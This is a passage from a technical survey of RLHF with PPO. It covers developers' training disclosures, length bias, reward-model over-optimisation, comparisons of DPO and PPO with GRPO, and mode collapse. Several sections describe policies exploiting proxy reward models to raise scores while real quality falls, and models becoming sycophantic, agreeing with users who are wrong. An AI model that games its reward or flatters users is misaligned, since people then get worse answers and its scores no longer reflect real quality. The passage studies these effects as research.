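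OpenAI also published *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in the format that the European Union's AI Act requires. The summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, text written by people and synthetic data. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of the synthetic data, and says specialised models may have generated examples of following instructions. Under "other sources", it says OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, some of it with experienced professionals.

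The summary doesn't show whether those professionals wrote answers, ranked them or drew up grading criteria. The form covers where the data came from, not what the developer did with them, so the absence of preference comparisons from the summary isn't evidence that OpenAI stopped using such comparisons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, is slightly more specific about the role people play. Anthropic says crowdworkers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection presumably means choosing between outputs, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. Anthropic doesn't say how many choices it collected or whether it used them to train a reward model, and it describes the training only as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in its constitution,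 a published statement of how Claude should behave.

The results in that card mostly come from the final versions of the models, but Anthropic notes that it also took snapshots at various points in training and had a version without safeguards. An outsider would need snapshots from before and after a preference stage to measure that stage's effect. Anthropic released newer models in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of their system card, covers the card's account of training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

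OpenAI said that the data for o3 and o4-mini included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This wording covers demonstrations, comparisons and ordinary ChatGPT conversations without distinguishing between them. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored OpenAI 0 on disclosure of how it acquired the data.

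The undisclosed part of training is now much larger than it was for InstructGPT, where pretraining took nearly all the compute. In his December lecture, Lambert shows estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67 to 7 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while later training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5 to 55 per cent. Much of the newer reinforcement learning trains models to carry out tasks as agents. The companies do not disclose in their training summaries how much of it still uses human preferences, or whether PPO is the algorithm.

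### Which claims outsiders can check

The table covers the main claims about PPO and output quality. For most of them, independent researchers can reproduce the training method but cannot run new tests on the developer's own models.

| Claim | What is public | What others have reproduced | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred PPO's story continuations 86 to 88 per cent of the time (OpenAI, 2019) | Code and sample outputs | The training code, in a separate study by Huang, Liu and von Werra, but not the human evaluation | How carefully the raters judged |
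| Labellers preferred PPO summaries to human-written ones (OpenAI, 2020) | Code, comparisons, individual ratings and a 1.3B model | The advantage over the references and the benefit of size, with GPT-3.5 as judge | How the labellers worked, and how the 6.7B model would do on new posts |
| PPO summaries scored somewhat higher for coherence (OpenAI, 2020) | Individual ratings and the rubric | Not tested separately by Huang and colleagues | Little about the calculation, since anyone can repeat it; the ratings themselves |
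| Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4 per cent of the time (OpenAI, 2022) | Method, settings, labellers' instructions and some outputs | The general method, on other models and data | The models, the comparisons and the win rate itself |
| Crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's PPO models to their starting models (Anthropic, 2022) | Human comparisons and a description of the method | He and colleagues found a gain on prompts from this dataset, with other models and a model judge | The gain in Anthropic's own models |
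| text-davinci-003 wrote clearer text than earlier models (OpenAI, 2022) | An archived index that names PPO, and the tests by Scale | Better results on some tasks, but no measure of clarity and no isolation of PPO | The starting model, the training data and the claim about clarity |
| Preference training improves the leading assistants of 2026 | General summaries of training, and results for finished models | No stage-by-stage test is possible from the training summaries | Whether there was such a stage, what it used and what it changed |

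## Controlled experiments on what produces the gains

Controlled experiments change one part of the training at a time. Each variation needs its own training run and evaluation, so most of these experiments use fairly small models and replace human raters with other models.

### Length

Models trained with PPO usually write longer answers, and raters tend to like longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's effect length could explain in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by user votes on Stack Exchange. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write better and worse replies.

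PPO raised the average output length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When someone asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the supervised model replied with one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO model gave much the same reason and also listed discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions.

The researchers grouped the answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if the answers had stayed the same length.

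Suppose that before training, 80 of 100 answers are short, with an average reward of 0, and 20 are long, with an average reward of 1. The overall average is 0.2. After training, 20 answers are short, with an average reward of 0.1, and 80 are long, with an average of 1.1, so the overall average is 0.9. The average reward has risen by 0.7 overall but by only 0.1 within each group, so 14 per cent of the gain remains after accounting for length.

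| Dataset | Total gain in reward | Gain within groups of equal length | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The share may be highest on Stack because the supervised model's answers were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is the least certain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths stayed closer together and the remaining share on WebGPT was 15 per cent, though the total gain fell to 0.20.

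#### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a further comparison, the supervised model wrote eight answers to each prompt and the longest was kept. Simulated raters built from OpenAI models compared the outputs with the supervised model's ordinary answers on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives each method's win rate, with average length in tokens in brackets.

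| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO rewarded only for length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the top two rows are practically the same. A reward that did not depend on an answer's content performed about as well as one learned from preferences.

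The simulated raters responded to more than length, however. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight supervised answers was longer than the answers from length-only PPO, but did worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains this. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model and so incurs a large penalty, so PPO may have reached the target length more easily through fuller description. If so, PPO improved the answers, but the learned reward model contributed little to the improvement.

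#### Where the preference for length comes from

Always choosing the longer answer would match the preference labels in 56 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 60 per cent of Stack pairs and 63 per cent of RLCD pairs. The reward models amplified this slight preference for longer answers. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The reward models learned little from most of the training pairs, and in most of the pairs they predicted confidently, the longer answer was the preferred one.

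The researchers also tried to remove the bias by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The method worked well on Stack, where PPO with the new reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's. The simulated raters preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's 57 per cent of the time. PPO can therefore improve answers without lengthening them if the comparisons contain something besides length that a reward model can learn.

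Changes to PPO were less effective. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, a penalty on length, and leaving long answers out of the updates. Answers still became longer than the supervised model's whenever training succeeded, and in several cases the reward did not rise.

These results come from small models trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added parameters. Larger models with all their parameters trained might learn to do more than write longer answers. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated raters may also favour long answers. That would inflate the win rates of both ordinary and length-only PPO.

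#### Why length mattered less in 2020

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, length accounted for only about a third of the larger PPO model's advantage over the supervised model. OpenAI measured human preferences and corrected them for length, while the 2 to 53 per cent figures describe a reward model's scores. OpenAI's summaries also had to stay under 48 tokens, so PPO couldn't double their length as it did on WebGPT.

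The labellers' preference for length doesn't explain the difference. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from the same supervised model, the longer one matched the labeller's choice 54 to 57 per cent of the time, much like the 56 per cent on WebGPT. But their larger reward model matched about 70 per cent of those choices, while the WebGPT reward model matched 61.5 per cent of its test labels. The summary reward model had evidently learned much more than a preference for length. It was trained on over three times as many comparisons, all about one narrow task and made by trained labellers.

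The reward model was still somewhat biased towards longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small improvements to existing summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model scored the edited version higher 89 per cent of the time, and people preferred it equally often. When the edit made a summary shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 66 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

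### Optimisation pressure

A policy can also be trained too hard against its reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies with different KL penalties against an earlier version of their reward model, then had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written references. The summaries improved at first. As the policies moved further from the starting model, labellers preferred their summaries much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher reward-model scores were worse. The policy with a KL divergence of 250 wrote long, poor summaries full of odd mannerisms, though they still conveyed the gist of the post.

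This is over-optimisation, and it also happens with measures that aren't learned. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used it to pick the best of many summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

In his course on RLHF, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in training runs, in which the reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline. The training curves don't show this decline because the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, even on prompts held out from training.

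#### A formula for the decline

Measuring this curve precisely would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

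They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For PPO, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

and for best-of-N sampling it followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

In these formulas, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it later declines. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Each method has its own values of α and β. The researchers chose the second formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The PPO formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

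The PPO curve peaks where its slope is zero:

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d_{\text{peak}}) = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at about 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20, and returns to its starting level at a divergence of about 148. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the peak to about 3.1 and moves it to a divergence of about 106. Gao and colleagues found that α for PPO was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. A larger reward model therefore lets PPO continue for longer and reach a better result.

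More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty raised the small reward model's score but not the gold score, so its effect on quality was like that of stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The result is compatible with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that people rated InstructGPT best at a moderate penalty, because in a run of fixed length the penalty helps determine how far the policy moves from the starting model.

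PPO moved much further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for a similar gain. At the same score from the small reward model, the two methods' gold scores looked much more alike, and PPO's eventually peaked slightly higher. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, PPO policies had also moved further than best-of-N for summaries of similar quality. A KL divergence that is safe for one method therefore can't serve as a limit for the other.

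#### Fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training, as Anthropic did each week. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, then

$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of the new reward models. It grows with the distance d that the policy moves and, more and more slowly, with the number of rounds k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the gain would then be unlimited too.

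The experiment's main weakness is its gold model, which came from the same family as the models it judged and so may share errors with them that people would notice. The experiment also measures only the gap between a reward model and its labels. If people choose answers that merely look right, optimising for their choices produces a further loss of quality that the gold score can't show.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It measured quality by win rate, as judged by GPT-4. The PPO formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length changed the relation between distance and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse, so training can evidently exploit other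 weaknesses too.

### Data, reward model and algorithm

DPO is the most useful comparison for PPO because the two methods can use the same human data and aim at the same objective. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where β is again the KL coefficient and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β times the log ratio of the two probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO puts the log ratios into the reward model's loss:

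$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It takes much less compute than PPO because it doesn't need a reward model, a value model or newly written answers. PPO may have an advantage because the model learns from its own current answers instead of a fixed set.

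#### The same data with two algorithms

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* came closest to separating the effects of each part of training. All its experiments started from Tülu 2, a supervised model with 13 billion parameters, and the researchers scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. They trained models with DPO and with PPO on the same comparisons from five sources.

| Source of comparisons | Average score with DPO | Average score with PPO |
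|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, ranked by a model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, rated by a model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better with every dataset, by 0.7 points on average and never by more than 1.2. Changing the dataset moved PPO's score by up to 6.3 points. With Chatbot Arena votes, both algorithms left the model worse than before, mainly because it became less safe. The best results came from UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated each answer on several separate qualities.

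Some categories showed larger differences than the averages. PPO beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed it by 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO models were also much more likely to work through maths problems step by step, which may explain their better reasoning scores.

Instruction-following scores are the most relevant to contextual appropriateness. Training on UltraFeedback raised the score from 44.2 to 52.8 with DPO and to 54.4 with PPO, so DPO produced about five-sixths of PPO's improvement from the same comparisons. Across all five datasets, the two algorithms were nearly equal on this measure.

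The researchers then enlarged the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters. It became much better at picking the best of several answers, but the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the benefit was in grade-school maths, where accuracy rose from 53 to 58 per cent. Choosing PPO prompts to match the test also improved maths results but not the overall average.

#### How good an implementation of PPO?

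A comparison with DPO also depends on how well the researchers run PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO often won academic comparisons when the best-known commercial assistants used PPO. They improved a standard PPO implementation by normalising the advantages, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen.

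| Version | Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | Introductory programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

The improvements to PPO made little difference on dialogue. On programming tasks, the basic version of PPO halved the supervised model's success rate, while the improved version raised it.

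With the full version, GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue answers to DPO's in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The gap narrowed to 36 per cent against 28 when DPO trained in several rounds on its own new answers, labelled by a reward model. At least part of PPO's advantage therefore seems to come from learning on newly written answers. Both algorithms beat the supervised model by a wide margin. PPO won 58 per cent of those comparisons and lost 13 per cent, while ordinary DPO won 53 per cent and lost 16 per cent.

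Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for DPO's weakness. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero, and the only comparison in the data prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, even if the first has 0.1 and the third, which nobody has judged, has 0.9. PPO can't give the third answer any probability because the KL penalty would be infinite. The example shows that DPO can drift towards unjudged answers. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero.

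The gap between PPO and DPO was widest in competitive programming. On a model with 34 billion parameters, PPO raised the share of CodeContests problems solved from 15.2 to 22.4 per cent, while ordinary DPO reduced it to zero. But the PPO reward came from passing tests rather than from a model of human preferences, so these results are better evidence about verifiable rewards than about RLHF.

#### Simpler policy gradients

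PPO can also be compared with simpler reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, treats the whole answer as one action and changes its probability according to how its reward compares with a baseline b:

$$\text{update} \propto \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

REINFORCE has no clipping and doesn't need a value model. One variant, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. If four answers score 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5, the baseline for the best is the average of the other three, 1.17, so its advantage is 1.33.

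Ahmadian and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that much of PPO is unnecessary for RLHF because training starts from a capable language model instead of a random one. In their experiments, REINFORCE-style methods did better than PPO. Google's experiment with AI labels supports their argument, since its summarisers improved clearly with REINFORCE. The gains evidently do not require clipping or a value model, at least for tasks of this kind.

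### What developers use in late 2026

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage from the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The same four scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.79, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.26 and the worst has −1.26. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. This method saves the memory and computing that a value model needs, but it requires several answers per prompt and gives no estimate of which part of an answer was good.

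In his textbook, Lambert cites two variants of GRPO from 2025, DAPO and GSPO. DAPO gives the clip separate upper and lower limits and skips prompts on which all the answers get the same reward, since every answer's advantage is then zero. GSPO calculates and clips one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token.

These methods became popular mainly for training with verifiable rewards. Open developers commonly use DPO to train on human or model preferences. Some of the newest models also learn from specialist models. The leading closed developers may still use PPO, but it is no longer standard in published recipes.

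DPO and GRPO take fewer computing resources to run than PPO, so the shift to them doesn't show that PPO produced worse text. The 2024 experiments found only small differences in general quality when the methods were trained on the same comparisons. They used models far smaller than today's assistants, though, and the ranking might be different for larger models.

### The starting model

PPO learns from answers that the policy already produces, so some of those answers have to be good. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) tested this in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* with five very small models, from 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained each model separately on children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text, using the same settings for all 15 combinations.

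They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token of real text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Perplexity before PPO | Combinations | Significant gains in reward | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Above 20 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The two largest models produced all three gains, two on children's stories and one on Wikipedia text. In a sample story, the supervised model kept repeating an exchange about whether a boy could do the laundry, while the PPO model had him run to the machine and wash the clothes. A coherence rating would pick up this kind of improvement, but this is a single example, and nobody rated the stories.

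Three fluent models, with perplexities below 20, gained nothing from PPO on news articles. Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a reward model that can tell good text from bad, as well as a fluent model to train. Their preference data may not have produced such a reward model for news. They made the rejected examples by cutting passages short, shuffling sentences or attaching the ending of another text. A model that already avoids such crude faults has little to learn from these comparisons.

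The win rates are also calculated, not observed. The researchers took the average reward before and after PPO, along with the spread of the scores, and used

$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar r_{\text{PPO}} - \bar r_{\text{SFT}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{PPO}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{SFT}}^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the best case, the reward rose by 1.355 and the spreads were 3.48 and 4.14, which gives 59.9 per cent. The formula assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, and it ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. More importantly, the scores come from the reward model that PPO was trained to satisfy. A win rate of 59.9 per cent therefore shows that PPO raised its target, and people might not prefer the new text.

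The threshold of 20 is equally tentative, because the researchers chose it after seeing the results and trained each combination only once. The one significant loss came at a perplexity of 25, while models with perplexities above 50 hardly changed.

The experiment is more convincing about why small-scale PPO fails. One common software setup froze the trainable parameters without warning, so PPO ran normally but didn't change the model. In models under 200 million parameters, low-precision arithmetic could push the probability ratios above a million within the first few steps. Either fault could make PPO look ineffective for reasons unrelated to the method.

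In larger models too, the gain from PPO on hard tasks depends on how good the model is before training. On Xu and colleagues' introductory programming problems, PPO slightly lowered the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, from 30.0 to 29.4 per cent, but raised that of a 34-billion-parameter model from 38.6 to 44.4 per cent. Solutions earned a reward only if they passed every test, so the weaker model had fewer successes to learn from. Gao and colleagues found the opposite on general instructions, where a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Both policies could already write reasonable answers, and the better one had less room to improve under the same reward model.

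## Side effects in theory, experiments and deployed models

Training a model to earn more reward can have side effects that a win rate doesn't measure. The model may give nearly the same answer every time, misjudge how likely it is to be right, or agree with users who are wrong. Raters usually see only one answer to each prompt from each model, so they can't tell when its other answers would be almost identical. The formula for the policy that PPO aims for helps explain all three effects.

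### What perfect training would produce

PPO and DPO aim at the same policy, the one that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its score divided by β, and Z rescales the results.

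Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a short proof in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where β stands for the inverse of the β used here. As in the derivation of DPO, the first step is to solve the formula for the score. Averaging the result over the answers of any policy π and subtracting the KL penalty cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

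The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so no other policy does as well as π*.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at first, which score 1.0 and 1.1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the second only 52.5 per cent of the time. Under the best policy, the second answer is e^(0.1/β) times as likely as the first.

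| β | Second answer's probability relative to the first | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 times | 88.1% |
| 0.02 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | More than 10⁴³ times | Practically 100% |

When β is 1, the policy gives each answer as often as people prefer it. At 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, it almost always gives the answer people prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly.

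*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that this exaggeration persists even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In its example, a 70 to 30 preference for apples over oranges becomes 90 to 10 in the language model's answers. If both answers start out equally likely, the formula produces that result at a β of about 0.39. At a β of 0.05, oranges would come up about once in 23 million answers.

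Real training stops well short of this point. PPO takes a limited number of steps and can reinforce only the answers it samples, so the formula shows which way training pushes the model, but not the result of a particular run.

### Whether the objective itself favours collapse

Researchers have often blamed mode collapse on poor exploration or badly chosen settings. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective would often produce it even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computing. Their argument compares two answers, y and y′, under the best policy, where Z cancels:

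$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = e^{(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

With a small β, the exponential turns slight differences in score into large differences in probability. When two answers have equal scores, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was before training, whatever the value of β. Equal scores are common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically gets 1. If the reference model gives one of two equally scored answers 100 times as often as the other, so does the best policy.

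If the answer that was less likely before training has the higher score, β determines which answer is more common afterwards. In one simulation, the answers scored 0.75 and 1.0, and their starting log probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. GX-Chen and colleagues trained policies at several values of β, and the more common answer changed between 0.15 and 0.10, consistent with the formula.

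They also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to reply with 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. According to the formula, equal rewards should have left the original split unchanged, so it can't fully explain this result unless the model's initial preference was already very strong.

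Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe how the ratio between two answers changes during idealised training on reward alone:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = p_1 a_1 - p_2 a_2$$

The update for each answer is p × a, where p is the answer's current probability and a is its advantage over the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers make up the other 0.2. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the update is 0.10 for the more common answer and 0.06 for the rarer one, so the common answer becomes even more likely relative to the rarer one, although both earn the same reward.

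This drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer then approaches zero. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back towards its starting value. Sinha and colleagues tested their account using GRPO on grids, reasoning puzzles and molecules, so it is still a hypothesis for PPO with human preferences.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of the less likely answers that score above a threshold, just enough to make all answers above it equally likely under the best policy. They tested this on a small chat model with a learned reward model and creative requests. The number of distinct kinds of answer averaged 4.0 before training, 4.0 after ordinary training with GRPO and 3.9 after ordinary training with RLOO. Two versions of the new method averaged 4.6 and 4.1. The standard errors were about 0.25, so ordinary training hardly reduced variety by this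 measure, and the collapse described in the theory was mild here.

### How much variety PPO removes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of PPO in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on OpenAI's 2020 summarisation data, first with SFT and then with PPO at a β of 0.05. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The researchers measured how much the summaries of each post differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

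The PPO model's summaries were much more alike. Kirk and colleagues show the LLaMA results only in charts but give figures for a parallel experiment with Meta's OPT models. At 6.7 billion parameters, the diversity of meaning fell from 0.45 after SFT to 0.06 after PPO, and a measure of distinct words and phrases fell from 0.79 to 0.07.

PPO made the model much more predictable on a given post, but it did not cause the stronger form of collapse, in which summaries of different posts also resemble each other. For LLaMA, diversity across posts fell only slightly. For OPT, the diversity score fell from 0.73 to 0.63 in the smallest model and was 0.73 both before and after PPO in the largest.

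The evidence doesn't extend to general assistants. In initial tests on models trained to follow instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference. They suspect that their measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, don't work well on long answers.

PPO also had benefits in this study. GPT-4 rated the PPO model's summaries above the supervised model's on Reddit posts and also on news articles, which the models hadn't been trained on. The PPO model's performance dropped less than the supervised model's on the hardest test, which used instructions with several linked steps.

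Kirk and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher values gave less variety and generally worse summaries. This contradicts the simple theory, which predicts that a higher β should preserve variety by holding the policy closer to the supervised model. PPO starts from the supervised model, so a very strong penalty should leave the policy almost unchanged. The cause was probably something in the training process that the formula leaves out, but the study doesn't identify it.

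PPO can preserve variety by means other than the penalty. *Escaping Policy Contraction* describes a version that balances the reward, the KL divergence and the unpredictability of the next token in each update. On three preference datasets and four models, this version raised win rates by 2 to 4 points over ordinary PPO. The share of the supervised model's answers that kept a non-negligible probability was 0.2 to 0.3 higher. Ordinary PPO evidently removes more variety than it needs to in order to improve answers.

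#### Diversity lost before reinforcement learning

A finished model's lack of variety may have come from an earlier stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the output diversity of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models after each stage. The Think line was trained to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line to answer directly. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

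| After | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Think lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples written by two other models. Instruct's supervised stage started from this fine-tuned Think model, and its broader data raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level. Instruct's largest loss came afterwards, from DPO.

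The study's reinforcement stage used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so it can't show what PPO does with a reward model. But the study shows that a model can lose most of its diversity before reinforcement learning begins, so text-davinci-002's odd behaviour, for example, could have arisen without RLHF. Reinforcement learning applied straight to the base model kept 93 per cent of the diversity on average. Kirk's comparison is stronger evidence about PPO, because it measures the model that PPO started from.

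Karouzos and colleagues also found that less variety in meaning can coincide with more variety in wording. On story prompts, the Think line's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. A user who asks for ten stories therefore gets better ones than the base model would write, but they are much the same story in different words.

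### When less variety is better

Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct programs on a set of basic Python problems, 38 per cent of the fall in diversity remained, and the rest came from the removal of wrong programs. On instructions with checkable constraints, 83 per cent remained, so on these tasks the models had mostly narrowed their range of correct answers.

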